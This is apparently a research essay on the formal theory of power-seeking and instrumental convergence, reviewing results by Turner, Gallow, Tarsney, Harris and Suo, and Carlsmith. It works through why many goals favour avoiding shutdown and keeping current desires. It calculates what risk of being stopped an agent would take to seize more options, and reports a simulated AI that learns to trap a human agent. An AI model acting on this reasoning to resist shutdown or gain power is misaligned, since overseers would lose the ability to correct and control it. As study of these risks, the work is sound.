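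The comparison relies on one set of options containing a copy of another. For each policy (a fixed rule for what to do in each state), Turner and colleagues record how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. One set of these records contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some states turns every record in the smaller set into a record in the larger one. In the accounts, each state in the restricted account is swapped with the state for the same option in the full account. This turns "stay on 0" and "alternate" in the restricted account into policies available in the full account, which also allows "move to 1 and stay there".

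If a reward function makes the restricted account strictly better, applying the same swap to its rewards makes the full account strictly better. After the swap, the full account can earn everything that the restricted account could earn before, and the restricted account can earn at most what the full account could earn before, which was less. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favour the full account as favour the restricted one.

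This allows a tie, as when the reward is 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. The six states in the example are the start, the stop, and two for each account. Of the six permutations, two make the full account best, two make the restricted account best, one makes stopping best, and one rewards the start, to which the agent can't return. "Most" reward functions favour the full account over the restricted one here only in the sense that the two accounts are tied.

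A penalty gives a different result. Suppose every state has a reward of 1 except one, which has a reward of 0, and the agent cares about its long-run average reward. An agent with a full account can avoid either of the account's states. An agent with a restricted account cannot avoid the state for option 0, because it must return there after every use of option 1. The full account is therefore better when the restricted account's state for option 0 has the reward of 0. The two accounts are equally good under the other five permutations, so one permutation favours the full account and none favours the restricted one.

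Turner and colleagues prove a theorem that covers more environments, for agents that care only about long-run average reward. Such an agent's choice depends on the patterns it can settle into, such as staying in one state or going around a loop. If one group of patterns contains a copy of another, and the groups share no states with each other or with the remaining useful patterns, most reward functions make it at least as good to end up in the larger group. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has only one pattern, so if the agent could instead remain in many other states, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, their example, moving left would get the player killed, while moving elsewhere keeps thousands of patterns available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

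The theorem concerns where an agent ends up, not what it does on the way. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the second action is best for two thirds of reward functions. Everything the agent could settle into after the second action is also available after the first, so for most goals the more powerful state is a detour. The result applies most directly at a fork where each branch closes off the other, and a difference in entropy rates requires the same kind of fork.

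### From a majority to near-certainty

One permutation proves only that at least as many goals favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. Turner and colleagues ended by asking whether an environment with a million suitable permutations would have stronger power-seeking incentives than one with a single permutation. Turner later answered with a scaling law. If one set of options contains N separate copies of another, then for every goal, at least N/(N + 1) of its permutations make the larger set at least as good as the smaller one.

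The proof extends the swapping argument. If a permutation of the goal makes the smaller set strictly better, there are N possible swaps, one for each copy. Each swap moves the highest utility into a different copy and so produces a different goal that favours the larger set. No two starting goals can produce the same result, because the swap can be identified from the position of the highest utility, and undoing it recovers the starting goal. Each permutation that favours the smaller set is therefore matched with N others that favour the larger one, so at most one in N + 1 permutations favours the smaller set.

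Turner's example is an agent that sees a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on the image. Its goals assign a utility to each complete sequence of images. Dying leaves one possible sequence. Flipping the second pixel leaves 10,000 choices at each of the remaining 49 steps, or 10¹⁹⁶ sequences. Any of these can swap utilities with the single sequence that follows death, so for every goal, at least 10¹⁹⁶ out of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 permutations of its utilities make survival at least as good as dying.

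The entropy rate is 13.3 bits per step if the agent survives and zero if it dies. Over 49 steps, survival gives 651 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 10¹⁹⁶. The law also covers less extreme losses. If the first move limited the agent to two pixels for the rest of the episode, it would still have 2⁴⁹, or 5.6 × 10¹⁴, possible sequences. The unrestricted set contains about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ separate copies of that set, so all but a tiny fraction of permutations still favour keeping full control.

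The law thus gives the same share as the calculation with independent utilities, but it starts from any single goal and its permutations and assumes nothing about how the utilities arose. It does require goals that can distinguish every sequence of images. Suppose a surviving agent on a 2 × 2 grid cares only about the final image. After surviving the first move, it has 4⁴⁹, or about 3.2 × 10²⁹, sequences available, but each step flips exactly one pixel, so only 8 of the 16 possible images can occur at the end. If death leads to one final outcome of its own, survival is at least as good for at least 8/9 of permutations, and a longer horizon would not raise that figure. The advantage disappears if goals score the agent's actions as well as the images, because a dead agent can still carry out as many different sequences of actions.

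The share of permutations that favor survival, however large, equals a probability only if all permutations are equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be likelier than others. Suppose simple goals are likelier, so that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability. Picking out one of N permutations can take log₂ N extra bits, which divides its probability by N. All N together may then be no likelier than the one goal that generated them. The description must also specify which permutations qualify, which could take many more bits in a complicated environment, lowering their probability further. Most of the probability might still fall on goals for which survival is best, but the scaling law alone would not show this.

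### When actions have uncertain results

The pixel-flipping agent controls its image perfectly, but when outcomes depend partly on chance, one set of options may not contain a copy of another. Suppose every plan in one set gives equal chances of three outcomes, and every plan in the other gives equal chances of two. Relabelling the outcomes can't turn one kind of plan into the other, so the permutation argument doesn't apply, however many plans each set contains.

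Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* instead allows for uncertain results from the start. Gallow assigns an independent random value to each way the world could turn out. These values all have the same average and are equally likely to fall above or below it. The agent maximises expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Between any two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, whatever their results. With three or more actions, the agent can be more likely to choose some than others.

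The first difference is a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. To derive this bias, Gallow also assumes that the values follow a normal distribution. The expected utility of an action with a single certain result varies as much as the values themselves. A coin toss between two results averages two values, which tend to offset each other, so its expected utility is more often close to the middle. This makes it less likely to be the best of several actions, and less likely to be the worst. If an agent must choose between one action with a certain result and two such coin tosses, with no results in common, the certain action is best with probability 37% and each coin toss with probability 32%.

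Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later. In a game called "Take or Wait?", the agent is offered a new prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With 51 prizes of independent random value, the first has a 1 in 51 chance of being the best, so waiting on the first day is the better choice in 98% of cases. The agent has only 51 possible plans, one for each day it could stop. This number grows linearly with the horizon, so the entropy rate is zero, and strong odds in favour of keeping options open therefore don't require exponential growth.

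The conclusion holds whether the agent commits to a whole plan in advance or predicts its own later choices and works backwards, although the strength of the bias may differ between the two in other games. A related bias favours keeping one's current desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and choose between two prizes later, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. Even if it also cares about which desires it has, keeping them allows two possible results, while changing them allows only one. If the values it assigns to these three results are independent, keeping its desires is best with probability 2/3.

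The bias towards certainty can oppose the bias towards later choice. Suppose the first prize in the waiting game is certain, but each of the 50 later prizes is a lottery spread evenly over 100 results of its own. If values are normally distributed, the chance that waiting is best falls from 98% to about 59%. Increasing the number of lotteries from 50 to 2⁵⁰ raises that chance only to about 79%, or odds of about 4 to 1. If each of those 2⁵⁰ options had a certain result, the odds for waiting would be about 10¹⁵ to 1. An exponentially large set of action sequences therefore gives exponentially large odds only if the agent can choose its results precisely.

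An option that leaves more choices for later can also be more dangerous. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death and face the same choice again if it survives. Most of its possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent that has randomly chosen desires and commits to a plan in advance is much more likely to play than to choose safety. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but gives at best weak support to the view that superintelligent AI would lead to catastrophe by default. When desires are random, an action can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely overall.

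A critic of the paper objected to how Gallow applied the even-odds result to sequences of actions. The best of all plans could still be more likely to begin with one first action than another, even though an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of two particular plans. In the critic's example, an agent makes small edits to the world and can use its first step to improve its technology, making each later edit ten times as large. The upgrade doesn't change how many actions are available at each step, so the bias towards later choices would not predict that the agent chooses to upgrade.

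In a simple version, the agent has 100 steps to change one number, which starts at zero. It can use every step to move the number up or down by 0.01, or spend the first step on the upgrade and move the number up or down by 0.1 on each of the other 99. It wants to finish as close as possible to a target that could be anywhere between −10 and 10. The agent has 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of actions without the upgrade and half as many with it. But the upgrade is better for about nine targets in ten, because without it the number can't get further than 1 from zero. The sequence count is misleading here because most of the extra sequences reach the same numbers by different routes.

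### Why no single ranking of power predicts every choice

Tarsney investigates whether a single measure of power could score every position and correctly predict which position most agents would choose. In this setting, each position offers the agent a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and we assume only three things about its utilities: swapping the utilities of outcomes gives an equally likely goal, no range of utilities is impossible, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

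Tarsney defines four ways in which one position can give more power than another, and proves how each affects the choice between them.

| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | Choice of an agent with unknown goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery available in the other position, and at least one more | More likely to choose the more powerful position |
| Interiority | Every lottery in the other position, with room to shift probability in any direction | Certain to choose it |
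| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose it as the other |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | More likely to choose it, but not certain |

Interiority makes the choice certain because the agent can take the best lottery in the smaller set, move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and still have a lottery in the larger set. General-purpose resources such as money or computing power might have this effect if they raise the chance of success at anything the agent might try. Survival usually gives at least inclusion, assuming a surviving agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information does too, because an agent can ignore it.

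The accounts show how the first relation differs from its permuted version. If the agent cares only about the sequence of 0s and 1s it produces, the full account allows every sequence the restricted one does, so no goal makes the restricted account strictly better. If the agent also cares about which account it uses, the two sets don't overlap, so only the permuted relation applies and some goals favour the restricted account.

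Permuted inclusion doesn't always make an agent more likely to choose the larger set. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. Going down gives a choice of two lotteries over A, B and C, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels A and B turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power in this sense. But an agent will go up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to go down.

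Many pairs of positions satisfy none of the four relations. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could cover these pairs as well and still predict choices correctly for every distribution of goals that meets the three assumptions. The proof compares two abilities an agent could have when there are ten possible outcomes. The ability to exclude lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The ability to promote lets it give any one outcome a probability of 25%, with the other nine sharing the rest equally.

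| Agent's utilities | Expected utility if it can exclude | Expected utility if it can promote |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: 1 for nine outcomes, 0 for one | 1 | 0.917 |
| Hard to please: 1 for one outcome, 0 for nine | 0.111 | 0.25 |

An easy-to-please agent chooses to exclude, to protect itself from the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent chooses to promote, to improve its chance of the one good outcome. Each type treats all ten outcomes symmetrically, since any of them could be the exceptional one. A complete ranking would have to put one ability above the other or rank them equally, so it would give the wrong prediction for a population made up almost entirely of one type or the other.

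Entropy rates and counts of continuations both assign a number to every position, which makes them complete rankings, so by Tarsney's result neither can predict choices in every case. The counterexample, however, requires outcomes that depend on chance. If the agent can bring about any one of K outcomes with certainty in one position and any one of L in another, the agent is more likely to choose the position with more outcomes under Tarsney's assumptions, whether agents are easy or hard to please. Counting works in that case for the same reason that it works for independent utilities. It predicts choices when each continuation reliably leads to its own outcome, but is not guaranteed to when results are uncertain or many continuations lead to the same outcome.

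Certainty also explains why Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute power. For every expected-utility maximiser, being able to bring about any outcome with certainty is at least as good as any other position. It would be much harder to predict mathematically what an agent will do in a world of many competing agents, where gaining power is risky and rules out some attractive options.

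### Random preferences in chess

Chess programs show the counting effect in actual play. A conventional program looks a few moves ahead, scores each resulting position and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their best move. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the scores with random numbers. With a search one move deep, the program played at random. With deeper searches it rapidly became stronger, even though its scores contained no information about chess. In *random evaluation perturbation factor*, a discussion among chess programmers, Isenberg describes the comparison as one between a player that assigns random scores at the end of its search and a player that chooses its immediate move at random. The second player lost badly, and by more as the first searched deeper.

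A version of the share calculation that includes an opponent explains this. At a depth of one, each move gets one random score, so the program is equally likely to choose any move. At a depth of two, each move is worth the lowest score among the opponent's replies. Suppose one move allows 5 replies and another allows 20. The lowest of all 25 scores is equally likely to belong to any reply, so 80% of the time it belongs to a reply to the second move, and the program chooses the first. At this depth the program favours the move with fewer futures, because the opponent chooses among them.

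At a search depth of three, the number of moves the program will have on its next turn starts to affect its choice. Suppose two moves each allow the opponent 10 replies, but after any reply the program will have 20 moves available in one case and 10 in the other. With continuous random scores, it chooses the move that leads to 20 about 88% of the time. Chess players call this freedom to move mobility. A position in which one has many moves and the opponent has few is usually good, so a program that favours such positions plays better chess, even without any information about what makes them good.

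Levene and Fenner prove a general version in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees with Random Leaf Values*. They say that one move dominates another if, at every later level of the search, it gives the opponent no more choices and the player no fewer. A dominating move is at least as likely to be chosen as the move it dominates, and more likely if the number of choices differs at any level. They assume that positions at the same level after a given move all offer the same number of choices, which is only roughly true in real games. If every move leads to the same number of choices at each level, all moves are equally likely to be chosen at any search depth.

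Levene and Fenner show that looking further ahead doesn't always help. As the search gets deeper, a good move can become less likely relative to a bad one, and recover only at still greater depths. To guarantee an improvement, they need further assumptions about the numbers of choices later in the game. Domination is also only a partial ranking, like Tarsney's relations. It doesn't rank two moves when one gives both players more choices than the other, and Levene and Fenner leave finding a more general measure of mobility as an open problem.

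Their model defines a goal differently from the other counting arguments. The program draws new scores for every search, so it has no fixed goal to pursue from one move to the next, and it keeps acquiring mobility without a lasting purpose to use it for. An agent with a fixed goal would eventually give up its other options to get what it wants. In the waiting game with 51 prizes, for instance, it would stop on the day its favourite prize came up, even if dozens of prizes were still to come.

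## How much would an agent give up to reach the larger set?

The share of goals that favour a position tells us how often an agent would prefer it, but not what the agent would pay for it. An agent may prefer the full account by so little that it would not wait a single step to get it. The strength of the preference depends on how much better the best trajectory in the larger set tends to be than the best in the smaller one. For the same three accounts and the same counts, different assumptions about utility give prices from almost nothing to a great deal. (Numbers without a named source are original calculations, as before.)

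### Measuring the gap by risk

Utility has no natural unit, so a gap between two positions means something only when we compare it with another gap. Tarsney describes a choice that allows such a comparison. The agent can keep its current position, or take a gamble that leads to a more powerful position with probability 1 − p and to a bad outcome with probability p. If U is the expected utility of each, the gamble is worth taking when

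p < (U_better − U_current) / (U_better − U_bad).

If the more powerful position has what Tarsney calls interiority, meaning room to shift probability in any direction, every agent with any preferences will accept some risk to reach it. If the position only adds options to the current ones, an agent may accept some risk to gain them, but no agent would accept any risk to give them up. Neither result determines how much risk an agent would accept.

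Suppose an agent with a restricted account has 50 steps left and can try to get the full account, but will be stopped permanently if it fails. Suppose also that it must decide whether to try before it learns its utilities, so it averages over them, as POWER does. This gives one figure for all goals.

If utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of N trajectories has an expected utility of N/(N + 1), because N random points divide the interval into N + 1 gaps of equal average length. Being stopped leaves one trajectory, with an expected utility of 1/2. The restricted account falls short of 1 by 3 × 10⁻¹¹ and the full account by 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. Moving from the restricted to the full account therefore gains about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, while escaping the stop gains about one half. The agent should refuse to risk being stopped for the full account if the risk is greater than about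 one in 16 billion, even though the full account contains the better trajectory for 99.997% of goals.

### Utilities without a ceiling

The larger set is nearly worthless under uniform utilities because they have a maximum, and the best of 33 billion trajectories already comes very close to it. Gaussian (bell-curve) utilities have no maximum. Suppose each trajectory's utility is an independent Gaussian draw with mean 0 and variance n, the variance of a sum of n independent rewards of variance 1. The chance that a given trajectory scores more than a × n is then roughly e^(−a²n/2). An agent with e^(hn) trajectories can expect to find one that good as long as a²/2 is less than h, so its best trajectory scores about n√(2h). Here h is the entropy rate in nats, which is the rate in bits multiplied by 0.693.

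*Extrema of log-correlated random variables* (Arguin, 2016) gives the precise result for 2ⁿ trajectories as n√(2 ln 2) minus a small correction proportional to the logarithm of n. In Arguin's terms, the rarity of high scores exactly offsets the entropy, or the number of chances to get one.

The formula gives 1.177 per step for the full account and 0.981 for the restricted one, so the gap grows by about 0.196 per step. At 50 steps, the expected best scores are about 57 for the full account and 47 for the restricted one, while being stopped scores 0. The agent should therefore accept a risk of being stopped of up to 17% to get the full account. The share of goals that favour the full account is still 99.997%, because that share depends only on which trajectory ranks first, not on the size of its lead.

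The choice of variance affects the gap but not the acceptable risk. If every trajectory's utility had a variance of 1 at any horizon, the gap would grow with the square root of n instead of n. The distance from either account to the stop would shrink by the same factor, so the acceptable risk would stay at 17%.

### When trajectories share rewards

When utilities are independent, two trajectories that differ only in their last step have unrelated utilities. If an agent instead adds up a reward for each step, those two trajectories share every reward but one, so their totals will be close. How this affects the best total depends on what each reward is attached to.

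If each reward depends on the whole history so far, the trajectories form a tree, and any two share rewards up to the point where they part. Mathematicians call this a branching random walk. Fang and Zeitouni (2011), in *Branching Random Walks in Time Inhomogeneous Environments*, quote the standard result for a tree with two branches at each step and Gaussian rewards. The best total still grows as n√(2 ln 2), but the logarithmic correction triples. At 50 steps this lowers the best total by about 3 units out of 57. A high early reward raises every trajectory that follows it, so high totals cluster together and the agent gets slightly fewer independent chances.

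Sharing rewards matters much more when the agent has to spend time without choices. In the earlier example of a 20-step application for the full account, the counts showed that applying becomes the better bet at a horizon of 63 steps if trajectories have independent utilities. If rewards add up, the applicant earns only average rewards for 20 steps and must make up the loss afterwards at 0.196 per step. By the leading terms of the formula, that takes a horizon of about 120 steps.

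Trajectories can also merge after they split. Suppose the reward at each step depends only on how often the agent has used each option so far. Over 50 steps, the full account then has 1,325 separate rewards instead of the tree's 2.25 quadrillion, although the number of action sequences is the same. *Properties of the limit shape for some last passage growth models* (2011) quotes a formula for this kind of problem when rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The best path that uses one option x times and the other y times has a total reward of about (√x + √y)². For a given number of steps, this is largest when the agent uses both options equally, which gives 2 per step. A tree with the same reward distribution would give 2.68, and choosing actions at random gives 1, so merging removes about 40% of what the agent gains by choosing well. *Majorizing multiplicative cascades for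 directed polymers in random media* proves a related inequality, in which a tree model gives an upper bound on a smoothed version of the best total for merging paths.

Rewards are furthest from independent when each state has a fixed reward that the agent collects on every visit. Loff and Skomra (2024) study problems of this kind with random payoffs in *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games*. In these problems, there is an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state. In a finite graph, an agent following such a policy eventually repeats a loop, so its long-run reward per step is the average around that loop. If the agent can get from any state to any other, it can reach the best loop from anywhere, so its best long-run reward per step does not depend on where it starts.

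Entropy no longer determines how much the agent would give up, because an agent going round one loop has no further choices to make. The POWER formulas of Turner and colleagues give 2/3 for the full account, 7/12 for the restricted one and 1/2 for the stop. The two gaps are equal, so a patient agent should accept a risk of up to 50% of ending at the stop to try for the full account instead of taking the restricted one.

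| Assumption about utility | Goals for which the full account beats the restricted one | Largest risk of being stopped worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each trajectory, uniform | 99.997% | 1 in 16 billion |
| Independent for each trajectory, Gaussian | 99.997% | 17% |
| Fixed reward for each state, uniform | 60% | 50% |

The assumption under which the fewest goals favour the full account is also the one under which an agent would risk the most to get it. So a preference shared by nearly all goals can be weak, and preferences can be strong on both sides even when only a bare majority of goals favours one option.

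### Goals that are hard to hit

If an agent cares only about whether it succeeds, how much it would give up depends on how rare success is. Suppose each trajectory has a 1 in 2^b chance of meeting the agent's goal, where b is the goal's specificity in bits. If the agent has N possible trajectories, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 1 − e^(−N/2^b). This probability is 63% when N equals 2^b and changes quickly on either side, so the agent probably has a trajectory that succeeds once log₂ N exceeds b. At 50 steps, log₂ N is 34.9 bits for the restricted account and 50 bits for the full account.

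| Specificity of the goal | Chance that the restricted account can meet it | Chance that the full account can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 35 bits | 62% | almost 100% |
| 40 bits | 3% | almost 100% |
| 50 bits | 0.003% | 63% |
| 60 bits | 0.000003% | 0.1% |

The extra entropy matters most for goals that are too specific for the smaller set but within reach of the larger one. An agent that has a 40-bit goal and does not yet know which trajectories would meet it should accept up to a 97% risk of being stopped to get the full account. An agent with a 30-bit goal should accept almost no risk. An agent with a 60-bit goal will probably fail in either account, but it would lose so little by being stopped that even a large risk may be worth taking.

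A longer horizon widens the range of goals for which the difference matters, but also shifts that range toward goals with more bits. If the same fraction of sequences qualifies at every length, a 40-bit goal comes within reach at about 40 steps with the full account and about 57 with the restricted one. At longer horizons either account is enough. The ratio between the two counts keeps growing, but for this goal the larger set only saves the agent about 17 steps.

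A satisficer, an agent content with any result above some threshold, has a goal of low specificity. If one trajectory in a thousand is good enough, the goal has 10 bits of specificity, and the restricted account almost certainly contains an acceptable trajectory by 20 steps. The satisficer then has no reason to give anything up for the full account. It may still have a strong reason to avoid being stopped, since being stopped leaves a single trajectory with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being good enough. As goals become more modest, the incentive to upgrade therefore disappears before the incentive to survive, unless being stopped satisfies the goal.

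### Impatience

An agent that discounts later rewards gains less from distant choices. Fang and Zeitouni's main results concern trees on which the standard deviation of the rewards changes halfway. If it is 2 in the first half and 1 in the second, the best total grows by 1.77 per step, compared with 1.86 for independent trajectories with the same variance. An agent can get within a bounded distance of that best total by taking the best position at halfway and then the best continuation from there, so it gains little by considering other branches. If the order is reversed, the best total grows by 1.86 per step and the best path usually doesn't pass through the best halfway position, so keeping many branches open matters more when the larger rewards come later.

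Discounting makes earlier steps count more. Extending the same pattern to a steady discount rate γ suggests that the gap between the accounts levels off near 0.196/(1 − γ), or about 20 units when γ is 0.99, instead of growing without limit. Discounting also limits how long the agent will wait. An agent with γ = 0.99 would accept up to about 18 steps without choices to move from the restricted to the full account, while one with γ = 0.95 would accept only three. The second agent would turn down the 20-step application no matter how far ahead it looked.

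For a 40-bit goal, the moderately patient agent gains the most from finishing sooner, of the three agents compared here. If success is worth 1 but loses value with delay, reaching it at 40 steps instead of 57 gains about 0.01 when γ is 0.9, 0.11 when it is 0.99 and 0.02 when it is 0.999. The gain is small at 0.9 because success 40 steps away is already worth little to the agent, and at 0.999 because the extra 17 steps barely reduce its value.

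Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, computed how POWER changes with the planning horizon in simulations of a maze. The maze had 31 open cells on a 7 × 7 grid, with rewards drawn uniformly at random. For a single short-sighted agent (γ = 0.01), POWER was highest at junctions, where the agent had the most immediate moves. For far-sighted agents, it was highest near the centre of the maze, where they could reach all the other cells soonest.

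As an agent becomes more far-sighted, the differences in POWER between positions shrink, even as their pattern becomes more global. Turner and colleagues' bound implies that when γ is 0.99, a lone agent's POWER can differ by at most 0.1 between cells ten steps apart. A far-sighted agent therefore has a clear ranking of positions but loses little by starting in a poor one, because it can walk to a better one.

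Harris and Suo then added a second agent. They first trained Agent H, which represented a human, to act optimally for each of many sampled goals. They froze those policies and trained Agent A, a more capable AI with its own independently chosen goals, to act optimally against each one. They computed both agents' POWER in each of the 961 possible arrangements on the maze, and measured whether arrangements that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other.

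| Setting | Correlation between the agents' POWER, γ = 0.1 | Correlation, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative throughout, although the agents' goals were unrelated. A longer horizon weakened it when the agents could pass through each other and left it unchanged when they couldn't. The longer horizon did change what Agent A valued. When γ was 0.99 and the agents couldn't pass through each other, Agent A had the most POWER where it could trap Agent H in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo report that signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly as they raised γ, somewhere above 0.9, but they call this observation anecdotal and show no data for it.

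The correlations show how often the agents' interests conflict, but not how much the agents stand to lose. In one example with γ = 0.1, moving Agent A from a corridor to a junction lowered Agent H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.653, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. The simulations also cover only one maze and agents that act optimally, so blocking may become worthwhile at a different point in other environments.

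### The cost of trying and failing

So far the agent has taken risks only for a modest upgrade, but Tarsney thinks some agents would make large sacrifices or take large risks for absolute power. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in what an agent can bring about changes its expected utility only slightly. Tarsney allows two exceptions, for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power requires very large sacrifices.

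The risk formula shows how much those exceptions can cover. An agent that is hard to please would accept much worse odds than one that is easily pleased. If absolute power has a utility of 1, an agent with uniform utilities that can already choose among 99 outcomes has a position worth 0.99 on average. If failure would leave it with one random outcome, worth 0.5, it should try for absolute power only if the chance of success is above 98%. Now suppose the agent values one outcome in a million at 1 and the rest at 0. Its 99 options are worth only about 0.0001, so it would lose almost nothing by failing, and a chance of success of about one in 10,000 is enough.

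Tarsney considers the most interesting open quantitative problem to be this kind of calculation for an agent with limited chances and a large loss if it fails. The difficulty is justifying a particular distribution of utilities and losses for a real AI system. The two agents above differ only in their utilities, yet one requires a chance of success nearly 10,000 times higher than the other.

Carlsmith, in an essay on when AI systems would have reason to "go rogue", breaks the incentives into parts. Going rogue means seeking or keeping power in problematic ways that the developers did not intend. An agent must first be able to plan, carry out its plans and consider rogue options. It must also care about consequences over a long enough period to acquire power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to benefit from hacking into extra computers, however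 useful they would be. Even if an agent meets all these conditions, whether it goes rogue depends on how it values four things:

- what it could do with the power (Carlsmith's "ambition")
- what it would have to do to get the power ("inhibition")
- what would happen if it tried and failed ("failure aversion")
- its best option without going rogue ("satisfaction")

If q is the chance of success, one way to write the comparison is that going rogue is worthwhile when

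q × (value of the power − cost of the path) + (1 − q) × value of failure > value of the best alternative.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company with a 50% chance of getting away with it. She would have to lie to do it, and if she succeeded, she would have to live on the run under a new identity. She might want the money very much, and it would be useful for almost any goal, but she could still choose to keep her job.

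A longer horizon makes the larger set more valuable, but whether an agent would try to reach it also depends on its aversion to the method, its discounting and the chance of failure. Suppose the holder of a restricted account has a 90% chance of seizing the full account, and failure means being stopped. If utilities are Gaussian with variance that grows with the horizon, the attempt gains an average of about 0.08 units per step. A fixed aversion to the method worth 20 units would then deter the agent at 50 steps but not at 500. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gain levels off at about 8 units, so the same aversion would deter the agent at any horizon. A chance of failure above about 17% also deters it at every long horizon, because the loss from failure grows in proportion to the account's value.

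An aversion to seeking power can therefore matter a great deal. Tarsney argues that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should consider an aversion to power-seeking as likely as an attraction to it. Carlsmith, by contrast, thinks developers can shape an agent's inhibitions, along with its satisfaction and the options available to it. Carlsmith compares this to how people prevent crime, both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

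Most of the terms drop out if the agent can take over the world very easily and in many different ways. It can ignore the consequences of failure, and it can probably find a path that its inhibitions allow. The agent then only needs to value the power slightly more than its best alternative, so even a weak form of instrumental convergence is enough. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic literature on AI risk assumes this situation. If AI progress were extremely rapid, Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" but not obvious that the first superintelligent agent would be in this position, because many slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and could help restrict what it does.

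## Does the answer depend on how futures are described?

It does, and a trivial change of description can reverse a comparison. In the three-account example, stopping leaves one continuation. Suppose that at each step a stopped agent can also pick one of three things to think about, with no effect on anything else. If those thoughts count, it has 3⁵⁰ continuations over 50 steps, about 7.2 × 10²³, or 640 million times as many as the full account's 2⁵⁰. Its entropy rate rises from 0 to 1.585 bits per step, against 1 for the full account. If every sequence has an independent utility, stopping is now best for all but about one goal in 640 million, although the agent has gained no influence over the world. (Numbers without a named source are original calculations here too.)

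### What goals can tell apart

In *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, Turner compares three kinds of goals. The first kind assigns a separate utility to every action-observation history, which is a full record of what the agent did and saw. The second assigns utilities to observation histories, which record only what the agent saw. The third kind, state-based goals, gives each observation a fixed reward and adds up the rewards over time.

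A small change to the three accounts shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent can always press either of two buttons, 0 and 1. With the full account, a screen shows the button it pressed. The restricted account does the same, except that the screen shows 0 if the agent presses 1 just after a 1 has appeared. Once the agent is stopped, the screen stays blank whatever it presses. The screen also shows which account is in use. The table gives the number of 50-step futures to which a goal could assign different utilities, and the share of goals for which the full account is best if those utilities are independent.

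| What goals can tell apart | Full account | Restricted account | Stop | Goals that favour the full account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every press and every screen | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 33% |
| The sequence of screens | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1 | 99.997% |
| How often a 1 appeared | 51 | 26 | 1 | 65% |
| The last screen | 2 | 2 | 1 | 40% |

When a goal can depend on every individual press, the three situations tie, because a stopped agent can keep pressing dead buttons. Turner proves that no first action has an advantage in this case if the environment is deterministic. The histories form a regular tree, in which every branch splits into the same number of smaller branches. Utilities can therefore be swapped between branches in either direction, so equal numbers of a goal's permutations favour each action. Turner writes that the best behaviour for such goals "will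 tend to look like random twitching".

If only the screens matter, sequences of presses that produce the same screens merge into one future. All 2⁵⁰ of the stopped agent's sequences merge into one, and in this sense its branch dies even though it can still act. The restricted account's sequences merge in part, and the full account's do not merge at all. The pixel-flipping agent's goals depend only on the screens, which is why nearly all of their permutations favoured survival.

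State-based rewards merge many more histories. If an agent stays forever with the last observation it reaches and cares only about its average reward per step, all histories with the same last observation merge, as they did on the 2 × 2 grid. In the accounts example, the full and restricted options tie, and they would still tie over a longer horizon.

Turner infers that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, might be far more dangerous with a random utility function over observation histories than an optimal reinforcement learner would be with a random reward function. Turner also concludes that instrumental convergence comes from caring about outcomes, and contrasts this with proposals for agents that choose each action by whether a person would approve of it. But in 2023 Turner added a note calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant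 to alignment", because reward functions are not an agent's goals and trained agents are not optimal.

### The action log

We can turn a goal about actions into a goal about observations by including the agent's last action in its next observation. A critic used this trick to object to Turner and colleagues' theorems in an online debate. The critic imagined adding to any environment a log that records every action the agent takes and affects nothing else. Different sequences of actions would then always lead to different states, because the logs would differ. If the agent always has the same number of actions available, the graph becomes a regular tree. When rewards are independent for each state, every position in such a tree has the same POWER. The critic found it absurd that adding such a log could remove an agent's reason to avoid being shut down.

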